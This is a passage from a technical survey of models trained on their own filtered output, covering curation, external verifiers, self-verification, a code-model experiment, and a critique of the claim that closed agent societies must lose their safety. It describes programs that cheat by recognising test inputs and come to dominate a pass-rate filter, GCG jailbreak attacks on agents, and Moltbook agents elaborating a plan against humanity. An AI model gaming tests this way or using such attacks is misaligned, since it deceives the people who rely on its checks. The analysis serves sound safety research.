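A training loop can converge perfectly and still reproduce bias in its real data. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data come from a fixed biased distribution, the loop converges to that distribution, at the same rates as before. If 3% of the human-written programs in the data contain a certain security flaw, a loop that converges perfectly produces a model that writes the flaw into 3% of its programs. The bias disappears only if the developers correct the incoming data over time, and for that case they assume a rate at which the correction succeeds.

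Real data can stabilise a training loop and still weaken a model's refusals. A chat model learns most of its refusals in a separate stage of training, after it has learnt from human text, and that text contains many direct answers to dangerous questions. If developers mix ordinary human text into each round, they draw the model back towards writing that sometimes answers such questions.

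## Loops that filter their own output

Developers who train a model on its own output rarely use all of it. They run generated programs against tests, collect the images that users liked best, or have a model grade the texts, and then train on what gets through. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the filter accepts an output $x$. If training reproduces the accepted samples exactly, the next model is

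$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\,r(x)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\,r(x).$$

Filtering multiplies each output's probability by its chance of acceptance and divides by the overall acceptance rate $Z_t$, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

Suppose a model attempts programming exercises. Half of its programs are correct, 40% contain an ordinary bug, and 10% cheat by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Correct programs pass the tests 80% of the time, because a busy server sometimes cuts them off. Buggy programs pass 20% of the time, when the tests miss the bug. Cheating programs always pass, because they compute too little to be cut off.

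In the first round, correct programs that pass make up $0.5\cdot 0.8 = 0.40$ of everything generated, buggy ones $0.4\cdot 0.2 = 0.08$, and cheating ones $0.10$. The total is $0.58$, so the next model writes 69% correct, 14% buggy and 17% cheating programs. In the second round, the same calculation gives $0.552$, $0.028$ and $0.172$, for a total of $0.752$, so the shares become 73%, 4% and 23%. The table shows later rounds.

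| After round | Correct | Buggy | Cheating | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 58% |
| 1 | 69% | 14% | 17% | 75% |
| 2 | 73% | 4% | 23% | 82% |
| 5 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 88% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 93% |
| 20 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 99% |

Correctness improves for two rounds, while the filter removes the bugs, and then declines because cheating programs pass slightly more often than correct ones. The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that would see steady progress. With a fixed filter, the pass rate can never fall, because each round increases it by the variance of $r$ under the current model, divided by $Z_t$.

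After $t$ rounds with the same filter, $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,r(x)^t$, so the model concentrates on the outputs with the highest acceptance probability among those the first model could produce. Some filter errors are therefore much more harmful than others. Rejecting a fifth of the correct programs would do no lasting damage if nothing else passed more often. But if one kind of bad output passes more often than anything else, it will eventually make up nearly all of what the model produces.

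Even a very rare kind of output can become dominant if it passes the filter more often than the rest. If one output in a million always passes and everything else passes 90% of the time, the rare kind makes up half of all output after 131 rounds, provided the samples are large enough that it doesn't disappear by chance first. Testing the filter on typical outputs of the first model would almost certainly miss it.

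### Curation by human preference

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop of this kind that already exists on the web. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged images end up in datasets on which later models can train. In the theory, the user sees $K$ samples and picks sample $x_k$ with probability

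$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}},$$

where $r$ now stands for a fixed reward, a number that expresses how much people like the image. An image with a reward one unit higher than its neighbour's is about 2.7 times as likely to win. If $K$ is very large, one round of curation multiplies the probability of each image by $e^{r(x)}$, up to rescaling. With finite $K$, no image can become more than $K$ times as likely in a single round, so small menus slow the loop down.

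The large-$K$ case connects curation with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chat models to human preferences. RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. Its exact solution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Since $t$ rounds of curation lead to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, they produce the same model as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. The effective penalty therefore weakens with every round of curation, without a developer choosing it as they would in RLHF.

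For any $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of $e^{r}$ rises in each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}\big[e^{r(x)}\big]}{e^{r_*}} .$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward within reach of the first model. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that the first model gives positive probability to rewards arbitrarily close to it, and that training can reproduce any distribution exactly. The gain is proportional to the variance, so the loop improves only as long as some outputs have higher rewards than others. In the limit, $e^r$ reaches its maximum and its variance falls to zero. If the first model gives positive probability to the maximum itself, the loop converges to the first model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, and outputs that people liked even slightly less disappear, however common they were at the start.

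Mixing in reference data, such as real images, prevents this complete concentration. With $\lambda$ curated samples per reference sample, Ferbach and colleagues show that the model's divergence from the best distribution stays bounded and that its expected $e^r$ is still higher than that of the reference data. However, the original distribution is no longer a fixed point unless all its outputs have the same reward. For loops without curation, they also relax the stability condition of Bertrand and colleagues to $\lambda < \alpha/(2L\varepsilon)$. In the earlier example with $L\varepsilon/\alpha = 0.5$, the new condition permits almost one synthetic sample per real one, while the older condition permitted only a third.

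"Reward" in these theorems means whatever the selection favours. When Ferbach and colleagues curated images by a classifier's confidence, the loop amplified the classifier's biases. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) ran a similar loop on CIFAR-10, and the loop generated more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest preference score. The paper also tested adversarial curation and found that a limited amount of real data was not a sufficient defence.

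The assumption of a fixed reward is also questionable, because people's tastes may adapt to what the models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) therefore lets preferences and the model change together. The coupled system also has equilibria, but the paper lists drifting preferences and loss of diversity among the risks. It proposes an algorithm that steers the loop towards a better equilibrium by choosing the reference data and their weight. Without such steering, a high final reward may partly mean that people have got used to the output.

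### Verifiers from outside the loop

An external verifier judges samples by information that the model lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study one in linear regression, where the model has to learn a vector of weights $\theta^\star$. The verifier has its own, possibly wrong, belief $\theta_c$ about these weights and accepts a generated example with inputs $x$ and output $y$ if

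$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le \varrho\,\|x\| + \sigma_c ,$$

that is, if the output is close enough to what the verifier would have predicted. A smaller radius $\varrho$ makes the filter stricter, and $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise.

This filtering pulls the model towards the verifier's belief. For example, a model predicts 10 for some quantity and generates outputs around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, while the verifier believes the value is 8 and accepts everything between 5 and 11. The filter removes many high outputs and very few low ones, so the accepted outputs average about 9.0, which becomes the next prediction. With the same noise in each round, the following predictions are 8.6 and 8.3, and they continue towards 8. If the true value is 9, the model is almost exactly right after one round, but further rounds move it towards an error as large as the original one, in the opposite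 direction.

The theorem on the long run has the same content. For a suitable retraining scheme there is a factor $\rho<1$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 \;+\; \text{(sampling noise)},$$

and the noise term vanishes if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit. The model converges to the verifier's belief, whatever the truth is. A stricter filter only gets it there faster. In the limit, the squared error equals the verifier's squared bias $\|\theta_c-\theta^\star\|^2$, so the loop beats its starting point exactly when this is smaller than the first model's expected squared error. A model trained on plenty of real data therefore needs a better verifier than a model trained on little.

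Yi and colleagues show that, in a single round, filtering reduces the variance inherited from the first model but adds bias if the verifier is biased. The round helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias and there are enough synthetic samples. Their long-run proof uses inputs arranged along fixed perpendicular directions, which keeps the mathematics tractable but is unlike most training data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, an October 2026 preprint, instead draws inputs from the distribution the model will later be used on, and lets the strictness of the filter vary relative to the first model's error.

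Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on an image generator initially trained on only 500 handwritten digits. Over 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the generated digits, and the model's FID, an error score for generated images, fell to 21.2. Training on all 60,000 real digits gave 17.6. Without the filter, the loop degraded severely. However, the best verifier had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the loop had indirect access to them. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In a second test, a small language model learnt to summarise news articles, and its scores rose over the first of 15 rounds before levelling off. The filter there also relied on outside information, because it compared each summary with a reference summary.

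*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which imperfect verifiers select data good enough for optimal performance, and reports that such verifiers prevented collapse when models computed matrix eigenvalues or summarised news. The theory covers linear classifiers, and Yi and colleagues describe its result as a sharp transition between complete failure and perfect accuracy. The two theories probably disagree about biased verifiers because they cover different tasks. A classifier can tolerate a small bias if the examples stay on the correct side of the boundary, but in regression any bias changes the answer.

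### What a model can gain by checking itself

When a model verifies its own output, no new information about the world enters the loop. The model can still improve if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. For example, it may rarely find the factors of a large number but multiply well enough to check a proposed pair. Training on the pairs that pass then teaches it to produce in one attempt what it could previously find only by trying many times.

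*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines this advantage as a positive generation-verification gap, meaning that verification accuracy is higher than generation accuracy. Generation accuracy is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Verification accuracy is the probability that the answer a verifier picks from $n$ samples is correct. The verifier can be as simple as a majority vote, for which the paper finds a positive gap on three test datasets.

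Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 70 of them, it gives the correct answer half the time and spreads its errors over many answers. On the other 30, it is correct 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A single sample is correct with probability $0.7\cdot0.5+0.3\cdot0.2 = 41\%$. A majority vote over many samples gets the 70 problems right and the 30 wrong, so its accuracy is 70%. If the model trains on the majority answers until it always gives them, its overall accuracy rises from 41% to 70%, but its accuracy on the 30 harder problems falls from 20% to zero. The gap between majority-vote and single-sample accuracy is then zero, because every sample for a given problem is the same, and further rounds change nothing.

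Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. It shifts probability towards sequences that the model already rates highly, which avoids having to search for them each time, but it adds no information to the model. They prove that fine-tuning on selected outputs is optimal in the worst case if the initial model has sufficient coverage, meaning roughly that it already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Methods based on RLHF can sometimes do without this condition because they explore during training.

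The size of the gap therefore limits what filtering can achieve. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models from several families and found that a variant of the gap grows with pre-training compute. On tasks where a gap exists, larger models may thus gain more from checking their own work.

### Whether a model's own confidence is enough

A model's confidence in an answer is the easiest filter to apply. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, presented at NeurIPS, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first show that errors in recursive training grow exponentially unless enough real data enter. They then let the model filter its outputs by internal confidence scores, and derive finite-sample bounds according to which this filtering alone can prevent collapse, even if all the training data are synthetic.

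In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), Fu, Wang and colleagues derive a bound for a closely related loop. The model samples pairs of answers to a prompt and scores each answer by the logarithm of its own probability. Training then shifts the model towards the higher-scoring answers. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the most probable answer to prompt $x$ in round $t$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its most probable answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, with high probability, at most of the order of

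$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),$$

where $q = 1/(1+\sqrt{nc})$ and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The bound depends on three properties of the model's confidence.

- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most probable answer, over all prompts and all rounds.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the most probable answer and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds.
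- $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the first model's probability for its most probable answer. If that probability is always 25%, $\kappa_0$ is 4.

The theorem also assumes that the family of models contains the ideal result of each update. Since $c$ and $\gamma$ cover future rounds, nobody can check them before running the loop.

The bound requires very large samples when answers are long. If the most probable token has a probability of at most 90% at each of 100 steps, the most probable text has a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. With $\gamma=\delta=0.1$ and the missing constants and logarithms set to one, the bound falls below 100% only if $n$ exceeds about 380 million per round.

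*Why Self-Rewarding Works* argues that repeated rounds overcome a poor start because the second term of its bound decays exponentially. But the paper defines $c$ to include round 0, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and extra rounds can improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The argument for iteration would need a version of $c$ that excludes the early rounds.

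A more basic limitation is that the bound guarantees only that the model becomes confident in one answer per prompt, not that the answer is correct. With unlimited samples, the update raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales, just like the low-temperature sampling that led to collapse in the previous section. The result called stability here is called a loss of diversity in the literature on collapse, although the process is much the same.

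Whether self-verification suffices therefore depends on whether the model's most probable answer is the right one. If it is, filtering by confidence leads to the same result as using a perfect external verifier. In the example, the 30 harder problems satisfy the confidence conditions about as well as the other 70, because the wrong answer leads by a clear margin, and the loop makes the model certain of it. Correcting such errors requires an outside signal, because the model's confidence favours the wrong answer.

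The same holds for refusals. If all refusals of a harmful request count as one answer and all compliant replies as another, the loop amplifies whichever is already more common for that request. A model that refuses 40% of the time, for example, moves towards always complying.

### An experiment with code models

A filter that depends on the model changes when the model does. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (June 2026) proves that filtering has no effect once the filter gives the same score to everything the model produces. If $r(x)$ equals a constant $k$ on all such outputs, then $Z_t = k$ and $p_t(x)\,k/k = p_t(x)$, so the model trains on its unfiltered distribution. This is true whether the filter accepts everything or a random quarter, and it is also true of external filters. A test that nearly all programs pass has almost no effect, as in the last row of the first table.

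The paper also bounds how far a model-based reviewer can move training from where a fixed external reviewer would take it. If their acceptance probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every program, and the external reviewer accepts at least a share $z_0$ of the output, the distributions of programs they accept differ by at most $2\epsilon/z_0$, summed over all programs. If the reviewers simply pass or fail each program, a single disagreement makes $\epsilon$ equal to one and the bound useless.

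The experiment ran four code models through five rounds. In each round, the model generated programs from a fixed pool of prompts and trained on 5,000 of them for 3,000 steps. One version of the loop had no filter. Two versions used external filters, which stand in for human review in the paper, although no human took part. One of these filters checked whether a program compiled, and the other rejected short or repetitive programs. In the last two versions, the model generated 20,000 programs and filtered them itself. One version kept the quarter with the highest probability per token, and the other kept the quarter for which the model rated "good" most likely relative to "bad" as a verdict.

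The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, in that order. For each kind of filter, it shows the version that did best on HumanEval+ after round 5.

| Model | Start | No filter | External filter | Self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
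| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every loop ended far below its starting point. The paper concludes that stable recursive training requires external verification, but the table does not show external filters doing better overall. Self-filters had the best HumanEval+ result for three of the four models, and on MBPP+ two models did best with no filter. This is likely because the external filters were weak. A compilation check gives the same score to every program that compiles, even if it solves the wrong problem. By round 5, 90% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed this check.

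According to the paper, the "good or bad" filter became a rubber stamp, with scores that rose while correctness fell. Rising scores alone do not prove this, because the filter always keeps the top quarter, and adding the same amount to every score would not change which programs it selects. The share of selected programs that ran successfully in round 5 is better evidence. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it was 32% with the self-filter, 33% with no filter and 90% with the compilation check. By this measure, the self-filter had stopped selecting for programs that run. Yet the model trained with the self-filter solved 12.2% of HumanEval+ problems, compared with 4.3% for the one trained without a filter. Either the scores tracked something useful that this measure misses, or the difference is partly chance.

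Other runs suggest chance plays a large part. When the experimenters reversed 5% of an external filter's decisions at random, the share of the original HumanEval score remaining after five rounds fell from 23% to 4%, but with 20% of decisions reversed it was 26%. A worse filter should not help, so differences of this size are weak evidence of which filter is better. In another test, adding 5% fresh, verified programs to each round left the model with 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without them and 36% with neither fresh programs nor a filter. Each robustness run used a single random seed. The five main versions of the loop also lack a control that trains on fresh human code for the same number of steps, so some of the decline may come from the fine-tuning procedure rather than the synthetic data.

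## The argument that safety must decay in a closed loop

A model that filters its own output by confidence may become certain of its mistakes or, equally, of its refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that closed loops always lose their safety eventually. (This is a different group from Wang, Niu and Li, who proved the convergence theorem for contaminated data.) They argue that a society of AI agents cannot have all three of continuous self-evolution (the agents keep learning and improving), complete isolation from human intervention, and safety invariance (the agents stay aligned with human values throughout). According to the paper's full title, "anthropic safety" is always vanishing in self-evolving AI societies, where "anthropic" means "relating to humans" and does not refer to the company. If the claim were true, no closed loop could earn a long-run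 safety certificate.

### The chain of premises

Let $\pi^*$ be an ideal distribution over texts that gives each text the probability it should have under human safety standards. The argument doesn't require anyone to be able to write $\pi^*$ down or sample from it. Wang and colleagues assume that nearly all of its probability, at least $1-\varepsilon$, falls on a set $S$ of safe texts. They measure how unsafe the society is in round $t$ by the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution the loop draws its training data from.

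In each round, the agents pool their outputs, apply any selection rule of their own, and draw $n$ texts. Each agent then refits its parameters to these texts alone by maximum likelihood. Isolation means that, given the agents' present parameters $\theta_t$, the next parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ do not depend on $\pi^*$. The sequence

$$\pi^* \to \theta_0 \to \theta_1 \to \theta_2 \to \dots$$

is then a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. For such a chain, the data processing inequality gives

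$$I(\pi^*;\theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\theta_t).$$

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$.

The rest of the argument follows a region $A$ of safe texts, for instance refusals of one unusual kind of request.

1. Finite sampling. All $n$ samples miss $A$ with probability $(1-p_t(A))^n$, which is substantial once $p_t(A)$ is around $1/n$ or lower.
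2. Locality of maintenance. Let $\mathcal N(A)$ be the neighbourhood of $A$, the texts that are similar enough to $A$ to keep it alive in training. If the samples contain nothing from $\mathcal N(A)$, then on average $p_{t+1}(A)$ is at most $(1-\eta)\,p_t(A)+r_n$, where $\eta$ is a constant between 0 and 1 and $r_n$ is a remainder.
3. Growing divergence. Suppose that $\pi^*$ gives $A$ a probability of at least $\delta$, while the model gives $\mathcal N(A)$ at most $c/n$ for some constant $c$. The samples then often miss the neighbourhood, and $A$ comes under "systematic decay pressure". Its probability flows either to unsafe texts or to a few of the remaining safe ones, and the divergence grows in both cases.

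The third step, the paper's main theorem, gives no rate of decay, and its only proof is the reasoning just described. Under the corollary, isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards degradation if training enters a stage where parts of $S$ have become as rare as $1/n$. However, the title uses "always", and the abstract describes the combination of the three properties as impossible. An impossibility result would have to cover every isolated loop, including those that never enter this stage.

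### What the inequality allows

The data processing inequality sets an upper bound on information about $\pi^*$, but it does not imply that this information must decrease. A loop that reproduced its model exactly would keep all of it. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the same inequality to self-training and describes preservation as the best case. It attributes actual losses to finite samples, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation, none of which are part of the inequality.

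In February, the Moltbook paper stated that information about safety constraints inevitably degrades. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in September with the same lead authors, is more cautious. It states that a loop can only preserve or reduce its information, and that the inequality does not determine when the information runs out or what happens to the model afterwards. It still cites the earlier paper as having shown that an isolated society gradually loses its alignment.

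A more basic problem is that $\pi^*$, as defined, is one fixed distribution. The parameters can't reduce uncertainty about a constant, so the mutual information is zero in every round and the inequality reduces to $0\le 0$. The inequality is informative only if the standard is treated as random. Suppose one of two standards applies, each with probability one half, and developers train the first model to follow the one that applies. If an observer can tell from the parameters which standard it was, the parameters contain one bit of information about it.

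But this bit does not measure whether the model obeys the standard. If the loop made the model reliably do the opposite of what the standard demands, an observer could still work out the standard from the parameters, so the full bit would remain. If the model instead came to refuse every request under both standards, the bit would be lost even though the model had not become dangerous.

The same separation between information and performance appears in loops that train for ability. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* describes a common pattern in which performance rises, levels off and then declines. If such a loop is closed, the inequality holds in all three phases, so it cannot explain why one of them is a decline. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors*, in its revised version, also treats the inequality as a limit on information that does not determine which methods make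 good use of it. (The revision also withdraws the claim, discussed earlier, that a loop must collapse if its share of outside data goes to zero.)

A closed loop can also become safer. In Wang and colleagues' framework, the agents can select training texts by any rule that depends only on their current state, such as filtering by confidence. If the agents already refuse a harmful request most of the time, this filter tends to make them refuse it more often, without any outside information.

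### Rare regions and the locality assumption

Since the inequality does not force a decline, the decline has to come from the sampling argument, which starts from a model that has already lost most of the region. Let $n=10{,}000$, $c=1$ and $\delta=1\%$. The theorem then requires a region to which the standard gives at least 1% and the model at most 0.01%. A model that matched the standard would produce about 100 texts from this region per round, and would have practically no chance of producing none. Sampling noise alone can eventually make the region that rare, as in the earlier account of collapse, but starting from a model that matches the standard, this would typically take hundreds of rounds. The theorem therefore describes how a region stays lost once a model has nearly lost it, but does not explain how a safe model gets to that point.

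The outcome depends on the neighbourhood $\mathcal N(A)$, which Wang and colleagues leave abstract. Training a network to refuse requests about explosives may also preserve its refusals of requests about poisons. If so, each kind of refusal has many others in its neighbourhood, and samples will rarely miss all of them. If the network instead learns each kind of refusal separately, the neighbourhoods are small and the danger is greater. How widely refusals generalise is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between models.

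The locality assumption implies a decline in $p_t(A)$ only if the remainder $r_n$ is smaller than $\eta\,p_t(A)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $p_t(A)=0.0001$, $r_n$ would have to be below 0.00001. The paper does not estimate $r_n$, so the assumption allows a region to stay rare without getting rarer.

Even with no remainder, the assumption covers only rounds in which the samples miss the neighbourhood. The simplest loop copies observed frequencies. If a region has probability $1/n$, the samples miss it in about 37% of cases and its probability falls to zero, which is a larger loss than the assumption requires. In the other 63%, its new probability averages about $1.58/n$. Averaged over all cases, its probability stays at $1/n$ rather than declining.

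The same is true of the whole set of safe texts. If 99% of the first model's texts are safe, the expected safe share stays at 99%. Like the coin in the earlier section, the loop has a 99% chance of ending on a safe text.

The danger can grow even if the average compliance rate doesn't change. Consider a first model that complies 1% of the time with each of 1,000 kinds of harmful request, where each kind has its own loop of this sort. In the long run, later models will always refuse about 990 kinds and always comply with about ten. The average compliance rate is still 1%, but an attacker who finds one of those ten succeeds on every attempt instead of one in a hundred.

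### What the divergence counts as unsafe

In the frequency-copying loop, the divergence from $\pi^*$ grows on average, even though the expected share of unsafe text stays the same. The divergence is a convex function of the model's probabilities, so random changes that leave those probabilities the same on average can only increase its expected value. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for this loop, but it does not mean the loop produces more harmful text.

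Wang and colleagues give a decomposition that shows why. Let $p=\pi^*(S)$ and $q_t=p_t(S)$ be the safe shares under the standard and under the model. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|p_t) = \mathrm{KL}\big((p,1-p)\,\|\,(q_t,1-q_t)\big) + p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_S\|p_{t,S}\big) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_{S^c}\|p_{t,S^c}\big),$$

where the subscripts $S$ and $S^c$ restrict a distribution to safe and to unsafe texts. Only the first term compares how much safe text the standard and the model contain. The second compares the mix of safe texts, and the third the mix of unsafe ones.

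Suppose that under the standard, 99% of replies are safe, split evenly between two equally good refusals. A model that keeps the 99% but uses the same refusal 99 times out of 100 has a divergence of 1.60 nats. Another model keeps the even split but raises the share of harmful replies from 1% to 10%, and its divergence is 0.07 nats. By this measure, the first model is more than twenty times as unsafe as the second, even though only the second gives more harmful replies. If $\pi^*$ assigns any probability to texts outside $S$, a model that never writes them has infinite divergence.

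Wang and colleagues' corollary counts both a lower probability of safe answers and a loss of variety among safe answers as degradation. A loop could therefore satisfy the corollary without ever making a harmful answer more likely. Losing variety can still be a problem, especially since they include factual accuracy in their notion of safety.

The argument about leakage into unsafe text has another gap. It uses the first term of the decomposition as a lower bound on the divergence, and this bound rises as the safe share falls further below the standard. But the divergence may be far above the bound, so it can fall while the bound rises if the model's mix of safe texts improves.

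The paper's appeal to thermodynamics does not close these gaps. Wang and colleagues describe safety as an ordered, low-entropy state and cite the second law, by which the entropy of a closed system tends to increase. In their theorem, however, probability concentrates on fewer texts, which usually lowers the entropy of the output. One of their proposed remedies, sampling at a higher temperature, raises that entropy.

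### A frozen copy inside the loop

Nothing prevents an isolated system from storing a copy of its first model. Since all later parameters derive from the first ones, the stored copy and the current model together satisfy

$$I(\pi^*;\theta_0,\theta_t) = I(\pi^*;\theta_0)$$

in every round. The system as a whole never loses any of its original information about the standard, however far the current model drifts.

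The system can use this copy to limit the drift. Suppose that in each round the agents invent a new reward with values between 0 and 1 and train on it with the RLHF objective from the previous section, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for diverging from the frozen first model. By that section's formula, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was at the start. With $\beta=1$ and 1% unsafe outputs in the first model, the unsafe share stays below 2.8% in every round. This guarantee assumes that training finds the exact optimum.

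The penalty also restricts learning. If the first model found a correct proof once in a million attempts, later models could find it at most 2.7 times as often. Developers could avoid this by applying the penalty only to replies to a stored list of harmful requests, but the guarantee would then cover only those requests.

Whether this refutes the trilemma depends on what counts as isolation. Wang and colleagues formally define it in terms of new information about $\pi^*$, and a copy stored at the start adds none. However, their update rule excludes a frozen agent, because every agent refits to the newest batch. Li and colleagues class frozen judges and fixed references as external signals, because these do not change with the model. Under that usage, the trilemma reduces to the claim that a loop which keeps no record of its original standard has no reliable way back to it. This claim is believable,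 but much weaker than the one in the title.

Wang and colleagues themselves propose using a stored reference. In one of their remedies, the system compares the agents with the original base model every few rounds. If they have diverged too far, it partially resets them or rolls them back to the last checkpoint that passed a safety check. They suggest measuring divergence from the human value distribution, but they do not assume anyone can write down or sample that distribution, so in practice the base model would have to stand in for it. This comparison could run without outside information after the start.

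*SAHOO* (2026) reports results for a related design that combines a drift index, which tracks changes in the meaning, wording, structure and distribution of outputs, with constraints that updates have to preserve. It reports that quality improved consistently on three types of benchmark task while alignment remained stable. It leaves for future work whether the drift detector withstands deliberate attempts to evade it.

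### The experiment with 20 rounds of self-evolution

To test their prediction, Wang and colleagues built two small societies of agents from the language model Qwen3-8B and let each evolve for 20 rounds. In the first, which used reinforcement learning, a questioner agent wrote questions, a solver agent trained on them, and the solver's results were then used to update the questioner. In the second, an agent discussed a topic with all the others in each round, and the system stored a summary in memory for later use.

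After each round, the experimenters attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. They used GCG, a method that appends a computer-optimised string of characters to a request to overcome refusals. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge whether each attack succeeded, and a separate score measured the harmfulness of the replies from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). They also measured truthfulness with the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA.

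With reinforcement learning, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1, attacks succeeded more often, and truthfulness declined. The society with a memory lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. Both trends match the prediction. The reinforcement-learning results fluctuated more from round to round.

The starting score of 3.6 means that the attack already produced quite harmful replies before any self-evolution. The experiment therefore tracked how well an easily attacked model still resisted, and did not test whether a model that reliably refuses ordinary harmful requests stops refusing them. The rise of half a point is also small for a set of 50 requests, since six or seven replies changing from completely harmless to extremely harmful would produce it. The text reports no repeated runs or error bars, and the experiment used a single base model.

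The experiment's main omission is a control group of agents trained for equally many steps on questions written by people, which would have made it possible to estimate how much the closed loop itself contributed to the decline. Some of the decline might have occurred with any training of the same length, since Qi and colleagues (2023), whose harmfulness scale the experiment uses, reported that fine-tuning can compromise the safety of aligned models even when users do not intend it. *SEABench* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison because it pairs each evolving agent with one that does not evolve. It finds the evolving agents considerably more vulnerable across task domains and types of harm. But it attributes failures to self-evolution as a whole, and its stress tests search for unsafe trajectories, so it shows that self-evolution can cause failures but not that every run must fail.

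The two societies also differ from the loop in the theorem, where agents refit to a finite sample by maximum likelihood. The first society trained on rewards. The second changed its stored notes, so a missed sample could not erase a refusal from its weights. The first also follows Dr. Zero, a framework for search agents, and its loop was not isolated if its agents could query a search engine. Wang and colleagues did not track the probability of any rare safe region, so even a clear decline in safety would not have confirmed their explanation for it.

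### Why Moltbook is weak evidence about training

The paper's other evidence is a set of striking exchanges that Wang and colleagues collected from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrine for it. Some agents responded to a post about destroying human civilisation by adding details to the plan, presenting this as hypothetical analysis. Other agents welcomed a proposal for a compact machine language built from 256 basic symbols.

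These exchanges took place in the text the agents were reading. The paper attributes the dangerous thread to the growing conversation, which diluted the agents' original instructions. An operator can undo this dilution by clearing the conversation, but that would not reverse a change in the weights. Because the cases do not involve retraining on the agents' posts, they cannot show that closed-loop training erases refusals.

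Wang and colleagues also selected individual cases, without reporting how common they were or whether they became more common over time. Some cases are open to a milder reading. When one agent published what looked like a secret access key, others joked about it but also warned against using it and recommended replacing it. In another, a user called for AIs to overthrow humanity, and an agent repeatedly posted the same irrelevant compliment about software architecture, which did not advance that goal. Because a user started this exchange, it is also doubtful that Moltbook was a closed system.

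### No built-in force towards safety

A weaker claim survives these objections. When a model trains to reproduce its own output, the training objective contains no term for safety. If an update happens to make refusals less common, the next round trains the model toward the new frequency, not the old one. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* makes a similar point about ability, since a perfect copy of a model is no better than the original, and there is no particular reason to expect a copy that differs by chance to be better.

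Later work mostly makes only this weaker claim. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes how an agent can keep an update because it was useful locally, although the conditions that made it safe do not hold elsewhere. It calls this a possible mechanism of drift and says that usefulness and safety need not be opposed. Similarly, *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that accepted updates can lower the true score, but not that they must.

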